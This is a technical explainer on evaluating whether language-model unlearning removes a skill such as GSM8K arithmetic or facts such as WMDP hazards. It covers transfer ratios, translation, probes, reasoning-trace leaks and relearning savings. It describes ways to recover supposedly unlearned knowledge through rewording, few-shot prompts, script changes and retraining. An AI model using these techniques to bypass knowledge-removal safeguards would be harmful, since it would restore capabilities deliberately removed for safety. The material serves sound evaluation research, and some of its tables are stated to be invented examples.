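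| French | Beth prépare quatre fournées de deux douzaines de biscuits et les partage également entre 16 personnes. Combien chaque personne en reçoit-elle ? | All five parts, and knowing French |

Rewriting a problem can easily change its difficulty by accident. The paraphrase keeps "two dozen" because writing "24" would remove a calculation. New numbers should be about as large as the old ones and give a whole number of cookies per person, which a program can check while generating them. The bare expression has three operations to match the story.

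Multiple choice also lets a model that cannot divide find the answer by multiplying each option by 16 and checking which product is 96. A developer who wants to test division specifically should therefore not rely on this version.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio expresses how far forgetting carries over to a changed version:

transfer ratio = relative drop on the changed version ÷ relative drop on the original test items

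A ratio near 1 means the model's score fell about as much on the new version as on the old one, while a ratio near 0 means it handles the new version about as well as it did before unlearning. The scores in this example are invented.

| Version | Original model | Unlearned model | Chance | Relative drop | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 8% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
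| New names and numbers | 76% | 10% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Multiple choice | 85% | 43% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| French | 60% | 24% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bare expression | 90% | 72% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems barely improves this model's performance, so unlearning affected more than its recall of particular problems. But the model can still do most of the arithmetic when it is presented without a story.

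The original model must also be tested on every version of the problems, because a low score after unlearning may have been low before it. The unlearned model solves 24% of the French problems. If the original model had solved only 26% of them, the relative drop would be 0.08 and the transfer ratio 0.09, and unlearning would have removed almost none of the model's ability to solve the problems in French.

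The ratio becomes unreliable when the original model barely beats chance on a version, because a difference of a few problems then greatly changes the relative drop. The ratio also cannot separate forgetting from general damage. To tell them apart, the developer needs questions in the same format that don't require the skill, such as asking in French how many people share the cookies.

### How ordinary models do on altered problems

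Ordinary models also lose accuracy on altered versions of GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models scored about the same on both.

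*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. A related set added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong reasoning model at the time, fell from about 95% to 77%.

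*GSM-Plus* (2024) contains eight altered versions of each GSM8K test problem. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 93% on the originals to 86% on the altered versions. Some alterations, such as adding an operation, make the problem harder, so part of this drop is expected.

Today's leading models are far stronger than these, but researchers still often test unlearning on small open models from the same period, such as Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem could easily halve such a model's score without any unlearning. The size of the drop varies so much between models that published figures for others cannot replace a baseline from the model being tested.

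### The same facts in four formats

Most experiments that change the wording after unlearning concern facts. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) had models unlearn what they knew about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King. They then tested the models by having them answer questions directly, spell out answers one character at a time, fill in blanks, or choose lettered options. The first two formats asked for the same facts as each other, and so did the last two, so a difference within either pair comes from the format.

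They compared four methods. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about each person. The other two, rejection tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), used questions and answers. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse questions about the person, with a reply such as "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The table gives the percentage by which each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B.

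| Method | Direct question | Spelled out | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 15% | 49% | 20% |
| NPO | 47% | 17% | 53% | 20% |
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 19% | 34% | 6% |
| DPO | 49% | 12% | 27% | 4% |

The multiple-choice column understates the forgetting, because guessing among four options gives the correct letter a probability of about 25%. After correcting for guessing, the relative drop for gradient ascent is 0.31 on multiple choice and 0.49 on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts, a transfer ratio of 0.63. For rejection tuning, the ratio is only 0.26. The ratio from direct questions to spelled-out answers is about a third for both methods.

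Ye and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure when the format changes. Rejection tuning and DPO work best on the format they trained on, and less well the more the test format differs from it. Gradient ascent and NPO work about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but they only lower the probability of particular tokens. After they make "1947" unlikely as King's year of birth, the model can still choose "A" when 1947 is option A, because training never made "A" unlikely.

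Rejection tuning also lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions about people the model was supposed to remember. It fell by 48%, nearly as much as the 58% for the targets. On multiple-choice questions, the falls were 5% and 6%, respectively. The model seems to have learned to refuse direct questions more than to forget anyone in particular. Its scores on MMLU and another multiple-choice benchmark hardly changed, while its score on a trivia test with open answers fell significantly. A developer who checked retained knowledge only with multiple-choice questions would have missed most of this damage.

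General damage to a model can also look like unlearning that transfers well to other formats. In a second model, Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of correct spelled-out answers about the people to be forgotten by 80%, more than for any other format. But the probability also fell by 72% for the people the model was supposed to remember, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers.

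To make unlearning less dependent on wording, Ye and colleagues edit one layer of the model so that it processes one person's name as if it were another's. The edited model then answers questions about King with facts about someone else. On Llama 3, this lowered the probability of correct direct answers by 71% and harmed knowledge of other people much less than the older methods did. The transfer ratios improved less. They are about 0.40 for spelled-out answers and 0.63 for multiple choice, which is no better than gradient ascent. The method also seems hard to apply to a skill, because it needs a name to redirect, and Beth's problem never mentions division.

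### Rephrased questions and worked examples

An earlier study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), reported larger effects. Doshi and Stickland rewrote questions as poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words, translated the questions, or put five answered questions from another subject before them. The largest relative increase in accuracy was 1,750%, when one model went from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%, so the 17.8% is not by itself evidence of knowledge, and the 1.0% mainly means that the model rarely gave a valid answer.

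Their results on ordinary biology are more informative. They used Wikipedia's biology articles to make Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B unlearn the subject, and tested them on MMLU's biology questions. Their two methods were RMU and LLMU, which is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. They reported accuracy on all questions and on only those that the model answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions that it answered.

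| Model and method | Test | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LLMU | Plain question | 11.7% | 20% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | After five chemistry questions | 39.6% | 62% | 64.3% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Plain question | 9.7% | 25% | 38.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Translated into Telugu | 29.8% | 96% | 31.2% |

Before unlearning, Llama 3 answered every question and got 69.6% right. After LLMU, it answered only a fifth of them but got more than half of those right. The chemistry examples contained no answers to the biology questions, yet they made the model respond three times as often, and its accuracy when it responded hardly changed. LLMU had therefore mostly removed the model's tendency to answer in this format.

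Zephyr, by contrast, answered nearly everything in Telugu but did little better than guessing. RMU may have removed the knowledge, or Zephyr's Telugu may always have been too weak for it to use that knowledge. The main results can't settle this because they don't include the original models' scores on the reworded questions. In these results, Doshi and Stickland also report only the most effective rewording for each model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

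A developer can do the same division for GSM8K. If a model produces no number for 80% of the problems but gets most of the others right, it may still be able to do arithmetic, or it may be answering only the easiest problems. The developer can then add five examples from a different subject to the prompt, such as reading questions with short answers, to see whether the model starts producing numbers again. These examples give it no arithmetic to copy.

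### Choosing an answer or writing one

Two models can have the same multiple-choice score but perform very differently when they write their own answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They measured each model's multiple-choice accuracy, then had it write free-form answers and used another model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The original Llama 3 8B's free-form answers passed on 70% of the questions.

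NPO and RMU both brought multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing, at 28% and 27%. On written answers, the model passed on 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that NPO removed more knowledge, because some of the model's output after NPO was a meaningless repeated string. The model also did considerably worse after NPO than after RMU on GSM8K and on a test of following instructions, neither of which it was meant to unlearn.

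Fan and colleagues looked at the scores the models gave the letters A to D before choosing one. After NPO, all four scores were low and close together, and the highest-scoring tokens were fragments of the nonsense the model would have written if it weren't limited to those letters. RMU resulted in the same accuracy, but it left the scores closer to the original model's and changed their order.

A model that gives all four letters nearly the same score may change its answer if the options are reordered. To check this, a developer can show each problem four times, rotating the options so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. A model that can still work out the answer will choose it every time. A model that always chooses B will be right exactly once. A model that guesses at random will be right all four times on only about one problem in 256. Counting the problems that a model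 gets right in every order is therefore a much stricter test than average accuracy.

Even with the options in a fixed order, there are different ways to work out which answer a model has chosen. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two:

letter scoring: choose the letter with the highest P(letter | question and options)

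text scoring: choose the answer with the highest (1/n) × log P(answer | question)

Here P is the probability the model assigns, and n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n keeps short answers from being chosen just because they are short. For Beth's problem, letter scoring shows the model all four options and compares A, B, C and D. Text scoring leaves the options out and compares "4", "6", "8" and "12" as continuations of the question. A model that had only learned to avoid writing "6" would fail text scoring but could pass letter scoring.

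The choice of scoring method can determine whether unlearned knowledge appears to be still there or mostly gone. A model that had unlearned WMDP's biology was 53.9% accurate by letter scoring after an attempt to recover its answers, but 26.3% accurate when it had to write the answer. Brief retraining also restored letter scores to about their old level without restoring scores on written answers, particularly after unlearning with NPO.

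These gaps were measured after attempts to restore the knowledge, so they don't show how far the two scores differ right after unlearning. Feng and colleagues suspect that these attempts partly taught the models to do well on multiple-choice questions. They recommend reporting how much knowledge an unlearned model reveals in every format, and choosing formats that match how people will use the model. For a mathematics tutor, written answers matter much more than multiple-choice letters.

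### Changing the language

Translating a problem changes almost every word but keeps the mathematics the same, so it should be a good test of whether forgetting depends on wording. Three studies from 2026 used translations of TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, and their results ranged from almost no transfer of forgetting between languages to nearly complete transfer.

*Multilingual Amnesia* used ten languages. After gradient ascent on English questions with a retain loss, the probability of the correct answers fell to almost zero in English. It fell to 25% of its earlier value in French, 69% in Arabic and 88% in Hindi. If chance is zero, the transfer ratios are 0.75, 0.31 and 0.12. Forgetting transferred somewhat more between languages with similar syntax, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method.

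The same paper had a model unlearn stereotypes about nationalities, again in English. This time, the share of stereotyped answers fell substantially in all ten languages. The two experiments also differed in what they taught the model, so they don't establish that unlearning transfers better across languages for broad concepts than for single facts. The stereotype questions were multiple choice, and the training rewarded the option "Unknown". Without an extra penalty, the model began to give such neutral answers to unrelated questions too. A habit of choosing "Unknown" could carry over to every language even if the stereotypes remained.

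Forgetting can also carry over from a language in which the model answers few questions correctly. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, a model that had learned facts only in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on them in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning them in English then lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, while scores on the facts to be kept barely changed. The model could apparently already interpret the English questions, because its score on them rose by 33 points when it was allowed to answer in Turkish. The effect was much weaker for a model that had learned the facts in Russian, where unlearning them in English lowered the Russian score of 95 by only 10 points.

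The broadest study is *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* by Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script. They trained three small models on the invented authors in 27 languages, one language at a time, and then unlearned a tenth of those authors in the same language. They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in that language, so that a method could not appear to transfer well just because it had removed more.

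Skow and colleagues defined complete removal by the score of a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. They measured the relative drop with this score in place of chance, so 100% means that the unlearned model scores the same as one that never learned the facts. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that omits the comparison with the original model, and GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

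| Method | Same language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

When only the question was in another language, all three methods removed more than 90% on average. A model that had unlearned a fact in Spanish usually could not give the Spanish answer to a Swahili question either. Such strong transfer is hard to explain as a reaction to particular words, since translation replaces nearly all of them except names.

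When the answer was also in another language, the results were much weaker for RMU and more uneven for SimNPO. GradDiff still carried over to most languages, but its average of 111% means that the correct answers were less likely than in a model that had never seen them. Losing a fact should not make a model do worse than one that never saw it, so some of GradDiff's transfer may be general damage or active avoidance of the correct answers.

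Averages across languages also hide the ones in which forgetting failed. After RMU, 75% of the knowledge remained on average in the worst language, which was often Russian, a language that is neither rare nor poorly covered in training data. A developer who found no remaining knowledge in French and German could have missed what remained in Russian.

Unlearning can fail to carry over when only the alphabet changes. Skow and colleagues had models unlearn facts through Hindi questions written in Roman letters. For one question, unlearning cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in the usual Hindi script. The language and the expected answer were the same, so a difference in meaning cannot explain the gap. The researchers found the same pattern when they swapped the two scripts, and with both methods they tried, SimNPO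 and RMU.

They also sorted English paraphrases into 25 types and compared them in pairs, counting how often each type gave the correct answer a higher probability than another type did on the same question. After SimNPO, questions with a changed modal verb won the most comparisons (68%), but they had won 78% before unlearning, so they were already easier for the model. Win rates rose after unlearning for paraphrases that rearranged the sentence, from 54% to 58% when a question was turned into a request and from 38% to 42% when the word order changed. The win rate fell for paraphrases that replaced words with synonyms. These shifts are small, but they suggest that a set of test paraphrases should vary sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

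One remedy is to add more versions to the forget set. For models that knew the facts in six languages, unlearning in English alone left 55% of answers across the six fully correct. Unlearning in the best set of three languages lowered this to 20%, and unlearning in all six lowered it to 14%. However, the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 13% and then 17%. The best set of three was not reliably made up of the three languages that worked best individually.

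### From facts to skills

None of these experiments tests a model that has unlearned GSM8K. Li, Sun and Weng blocked GSM8K with Key Space Detection, but they tested it only in its original form. Their closest result on transfer is indirect evidence that the block let through most of MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. Lee, Foote and colleagues unlearned multiplication and division, but they trained on equations and word problems together, so we can't tell whether forgetting one would have carried over to the other.

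Transfer could be either stronger or weaker for skills than for facts. A fact has one answer, so a method can hide it by making a few tokens unlikely. The answers to arithmetic problems are numbers that also appear in many other texts, and a new problem usually has a different answer from any in the forget set. Making "6" unlikely after Beth's problem does not stop a model from finding that Omar's guests get 9 rolls each. A model that fails on new names and numbers has therefore lost more than a list of answers. The version with new names and numbers should usually have a high transfer ratio after any method that lowers the score on held-out GSM8K problems.

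An unlearning method is probably more likely to learn to react to a format when the target is a skill than when it is a set of facts. Facts about 200 people come with 200 names, and the method can tie the forgetting to those names. GSM8K problems share no such name, but every problem in the forget set has a short story, a few numbers and a final question. Rejection tuning spread from questions about the targets to questions about other people in much the same way. Low transfer ratios for bare expressions and code would be unsurprising, and a developer who defined the skill as arithmetic would have to treat them as a failure.

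The effect of translation is harder to predict. Digits and operation signs look the same in English and French, so the model may use the same calculations for both versions of Beth's problem, even if it processes the stories differently. If so, removing those calculations would affect both languages, whereas a learned reaction to English stories might not change the French answers. A high transfer ratio for French could mean that the model lost arithmetic, or that it reacts to short stories with numbers in any language. The bare expression helps distinguish these explanations because it contains no story and needs no translation.

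A developer who adds new formats to the forget set after a failed test should hold out others for the next test. Once a model has been trained to forget bare arithmetic expressions, its score on them is no better evidence of whether the skill is gone than its GSM8K score was. The next test could use code reading or invoice splitting, as long as the developer has already recorded the original model's scores on those tasks.

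## Looking for the skill inside the model

A model that answers 9 to Beth's problem may still have worked out 6 first. Tests of the final answer cannot detect this, however many wordings and formats they cover, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the probabilities it gives to particular texts, and any reasoning it writes before its answer.

### Reading the answer from the activations

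A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the recipe given by *LUMOS* (2026), they pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, run both pairs through the model, and record the activations at the last token. For each layer, they then fit a formula that separates the correct pairs from the incorrect ones:

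P(answer is correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For Beth's problem, the probe would take as input the activations after "6" and after "9". If it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones on problems outside its training set, the activations contain information about the answer, whatever the model writes.

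Zhang and colleagues trained probes like this on the fifth-to-last layer in their random-label experiments. They compared the original model with versions fine-tuned on correct answers and versions that had undergone forgetting. Forgetting had little effect on the probes' accuracy on new questions, even for tasks where the model had begun to guess. Probes on most other layers gave similar results, except for the very early and very late layers.

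### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

The probe is trained on correct answers, so it might learn the task from them instead of finding knowledge already in the model. Zhang and colleagues report no control for this, and their comparison does not rule it out, because a probe that learned the task from its training data could do equally well before and after unlearning.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe's ability to memorise.

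selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but its result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still recommends this control.

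*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a control can be too unlike the real task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A control can instead test for a specific suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat the controls by an average of 0.284. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the average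 margin was 0.263.

For arithmetic, one likely shortcut is the size of the answer. If the incorrect answers are usually too large, a probe can reject them without any information about the calculation. To check for this, a developer can shuffle the labels among answers of similar size, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and see whether the original probe does much better.

The objection is more serious for skills than for facts. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe, with enough training data, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Beth's problem contains all the numbers needed to reach 6, so a powerful probe could do the division itself. It could not find an invented author's birthday this way, because the question does not contain the date.

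*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a decoder for each layer that writes out whole answers, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. On several benchmarks, including TOFU, the decoders recovered forget-set answers they had not been trained on, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information from the model's output stage. This is good evidence for facts like TOFU's, which are about invented authors, but on arithmetic a decoder might learn to calculate the answers itself. A linear probe is safer there because a weighted sum is very unlikely to learn division from a thousand examples.

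It also helps to train the same probe on a reference model, a comparable model that was never taught the skill. The need for this is clearest in image recognition. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that four unlearning methods reduced accuracy on one class of images to about zero, yet a linear probe still recognised 70% to 83% of those images. But a network never trained on cats would still have learned about fur and ears from dogs, and a probe trained on labelled cats could use that. Only probe accuracy above the reference model's is evidence that something survived unlearning.

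A failed probe doesn't prove erasure either, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, or it may have moved. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image models that had learned a second task after the first. Probes for the first task became much less accurate, but a linear transformation that realigned the new activations with the old ones restored most of the lost accuracy. A developer should therefore train a new probe on the unlearned model rather than reuse one trained on the original.

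### The probability of an answer and of its working

Another approach is to give the model a correct solution and measure the probability it assigns to each token. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* did this for the MATH problems in its forget set, separately for the worked solutions and the short final answers. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token.

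| Method | Worked solution | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient ascent | −0.143 | +0.975 |
| MAST | −0.0117 | +0.078 |

After full gradient ascent, the model assigned a typical solution token about 13% less probability than before (e^−0.143 = 0.87), but a typical answer token about 2.7 times as much (e^0.975 = 2.65). Yet it solved only 22 of the target problems, down from 45. Similarly, in all eight problems that the model solved before MAST but not after, the solution became less likely and the final answer did not.

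Both changes can happen because the result depends on the text that comes before the answer. If the model is given the correct working, it only has to finish the calculation, so a model that can no longer set up Beth's problem may still complete "8 × 12 = 96, and 96 ÷ 16 =" with 6. When it writes its own solution, small losses add up. A drop of 0.143 in log-probability per token makes a particular 100-token solution about 1.6 million times less likely, though the model might still find another correct one.

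If the model is given only the question, the explanation may be simpler. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so making the usual opening of a solution less likely makes other continuations more likely, possibly including a bare number, right or wrong. To check, a developer can compare log P(6) − log P(9) before and after unlearning. If both numbers have become more likely but the difference has shrunk to zero, the model is more likely to answer with a bare number but no longer favors the right one.

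Accuracy measures whether the model can produce a whole chain of steps, while the answer's likelihood depends on a few tokens at the end. Judging by likelihood alone, one would conclude that full gradient ascent had failed completely, even though the model now solved half as many problems.

### Reasoning that gives the answer away

Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two of these models, using WMDP. They counted a trace as leaking if another language model judged that it contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

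| Model | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Leaking traces before | Leaking traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.8% | 30.7% | 72.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75.7% | 30.6% | 86.5% | 31.2% |

Both models' final answers were only slightly better than guessing, but between a fifth and a third of the traces still leaked. Some of these leaks may be lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing will sometimes rule out a wrong option. *R-TOFU* (2025) found the same kind of leak with invented authors. It also found that making the model skip or shorten its reasoning could bring back forgotten content, so a clean trace under one setting doesn't show that the content is gone.

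Wang and colleagues extended RMU to the traces, which lowered the leak rate to 1.0% in the smaller model and zero in the larger one. But a trace can also be free of leaks because the model has broken down. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tried the extended method on invented authors, and reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the forget-set prompts. The model typically repeated itself without reaching an answer. A developer should therefore report how many traces are coherent and complete, as well as how many leak.

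For arithmetic, traces can be stronger evidence than probes. If a model writes "96 ÷ 16 = 6" and then gives 9 as its final answer, the trace shows that it did the division, and no classifier is needed to detect it. If this happens regularly on new problems, the model still has the skill and has only stopped reporting the result.

### Comparing activations before and after

Probes test for one kind of information. Researchers can also give the original and unlearned models the same texts and measure how much their activations differ overall. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses several such measures, two of which are fairly easy to interpret.

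The first uses principal components, the directions in which the original model's activations vary most from text to text. For each layer, Xu and colleagues measure how far the average activation has moved along the first two components (d₁ and d₂), then average over the layers:

mean PCA distance = average over layers of √(d₁² + d₂²)

The other measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. It compares how the two models group the texts. For every pair of texts i and j, K_ij is the similarity of their activations in the original model and M_ij is the similarity in the unlearned model, both measured after subtracting each model's average activation.

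CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij ÷ √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and close to 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common. If unlearning added the same amount to every text's activations, the PCA distance could be large, but CKA would stay at 1. CKA can be misleadingly high when there are few texts and many neurons, because each text is then similar mainly to itself in both models. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

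Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open language model, unlearn a single set of texts. Its accuracy on those texts fell by at least 13 percentage points, but CKA stayed close to 1 and the PCA shifts were small. They then made 100 unlearning requests in a row at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Accuracy started at 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

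| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.00003 | About 0% | About 0% | 133.2 | 121.5 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three models. Measured by PCA distance, the third changed more than ten times as much as the others, and it was the only one that brief retraining could not restore. In all three, activations for the retain set moved nearly as far as those for the forget set, so the change was not specific to the target.

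These distances are not comparable across models. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.1% on its forget set with a distance of only 1.8, while Qwen3-14B still scored 75.2% with a distance of 25.9. A developer can compare distances between runs on one model, or between forget and retain texts, but cannot use a distance from one model as the threshold for erasure in another.

### Targeted change or general collapse?

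Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare changes on three collections of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. Instead of activations, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter. They square the gradient for every parameter, average over the texts, and put the results in a list F:

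shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖ × 100%

They subtract the shift on related text from the shift on the forget set to get the adjacency gap, which is positive if unlearning affected the forget set more than the related text. They also divide the shift on general text by the larger of the other two shifts. If this ratio is at least 0.75 and the general shift is above 1%, they class the change as globally destructive. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, they class it as no change. They class all other cases by the sign of the adjacency gap. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP.

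| Method | Shift, forget set | Shift, related text | Shift, general text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | Partly localized |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | Mostly collateral |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | Mostly collateral |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | Globally destructive |

The measure is most convincing at identifying collapse. The figure for general text after gradient ascent is very uncertain, but the model's perplexity on that text, a standard measure of how poorly it predicts text, also rose about a thousandfold. The evidence that RMU was selective is weaker, because the two shifts differ by only one percentage point and their 95% intervals overlap. RMU was also classified differently on Zephyr-7B, where related text changed at least as much as the target.

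The adjacency gap did not match the models' behaviour well, and its correlation with the equivalent gap in accuracy was −0.13 across 12 methods. DPO changed the parameter sensitivities for related text far more than those for the target, but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Ataee and Triantafillou say that such a shift may reflect removal, suppression or a different route to the same answer, so it cannot by itself show that knowledge is gone.

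For word problems, the related text could be sums without a story if the target is problem solving, or reading comprehension questions about short stories if the target is arithmetic.

### Information that the model cannot use

Suppose a linear probe picks the right answer to 90% of new division problems from an unlearned model's activations and passes the control, but is only 55% accurate on a never-trained reference model. This is strong evidence against erasure, because the unlearned model holds information that a model without the skill lacks. But it doesn't show that the model can still divide. The probe has learned to get the answer from the activations, and unlearning may have left the model unable to do the same. If the model also fails division problems in every format and its traces contain no correct divisions, users may be unable to get it to divide at all.

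That may be good enough for a company that controls all access to the model. If the company publishes the parameters, the remaining information matters more, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the model further.

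## Measuring how fast the skill comes back

A model that still has most of what it needs for division should relearn it faster than a model that never could divide. A relearning probe tests this by briefly retraining the unlearned model and recording how its score rises. Retraining can reveal abilities that changing the prompt does not. Xu and colleagues lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on a forget set from 78.9% to zero, then tried to restore it by rewording the inputs and by putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.03%, but retraining raised it to 78.2%.

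Psychologists have measured memory this way since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. Relearning a list took less work than learning it the first time. Ebbinghaus called the difference savings, and took it as a sign that he had kept something of a list he could not recall.

### Data, budget and test

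The retraining data can come from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated dataset. Xu and colleagues compared all three on Yi-6B after it had unlearned scientific abstracts and program code over 100 consecutive requests. The table gives the model's accuracy on the forget set after retraining.

| Amount of retraining text, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
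|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on the forget set restores the score fastest, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, because the model may be learning the texts again. Retraining on unrelated text cannot teach the model what the abstracts say, but it can restore general language ability. A fluent model can predict much of an abstract it has never read, so the 65.7% probably doesn't all come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

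The result also depends on the amount of retraining text. Retraining on text from the retain set restored almost nothing when there was a tenth as much of it as in the forget set, but nearly everything when the amounts were equal. Xu and colleagues usually match the amount of retraining text to the size of the forget set. Reporting the score at each amount of retraining is more informative than reporting it at only one.

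The retraining used as a probe can itself damage the model. In another experiment, six unlearning requests with NPO at a high learning rate lowered Yi-6B's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 24.7%, and retraining then lowered it to 2.0%. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude that the model had permanently lost its arithmetic skill. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the retraining at ten learning rates and taking the best score at each point on the curve.

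The test needs questions that are not in the retraining data. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on the forget set sometimes ended up higher than it was originally, in one case 83.8% compared with 78.9%. They suggest that unlearning may help the model reorganise what it knows. But they had retrained the model on the forget set too, so extra training on the test questions is a simpler explanation.

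Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a design that avoids this. They divide the forget set into two parts, of 80% and 20%, that share as little information as possible. They make the model unlearn both parts, then retrain it on the larger one and test it on the smaller one. One of their datasets contains the dates of twentieth-century events. Relearning the date of one event does not teach the model the date of another, so if the other dates come back too, the model probably still held them after unlearning.

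Held-out questions alone can't show whether a model is relearning a skill or learning it for the first time. Anyone who practises division on 80% of a set of problems will get better at the other 20%, whether or not they could divide before. The developer also needs a baseline to compare the learning curve with.

### Calculating savings

The natural comparison is a never-trained reference model, as it is for linear probes. The developer retrains both models on the same data and counts how much training each needs to reach a target score:

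savings = 1 − (training needed by the unlearned model ÷ training needed by the reference model)

Savings of 0 mean the unlearned model learns the skill no faster than a reference model that never had it. Savings close to 1 mean the unlearned model needs almost no retraining, and negative savings mean it learns more slowly than the reference model. The scores in this example are invented.

| Steps of retraining | 0 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
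|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 8% | 36% | 60% | 69% | 74% |
| Never-trained reference | 4% | 5% | 17% | 36% | 60% |

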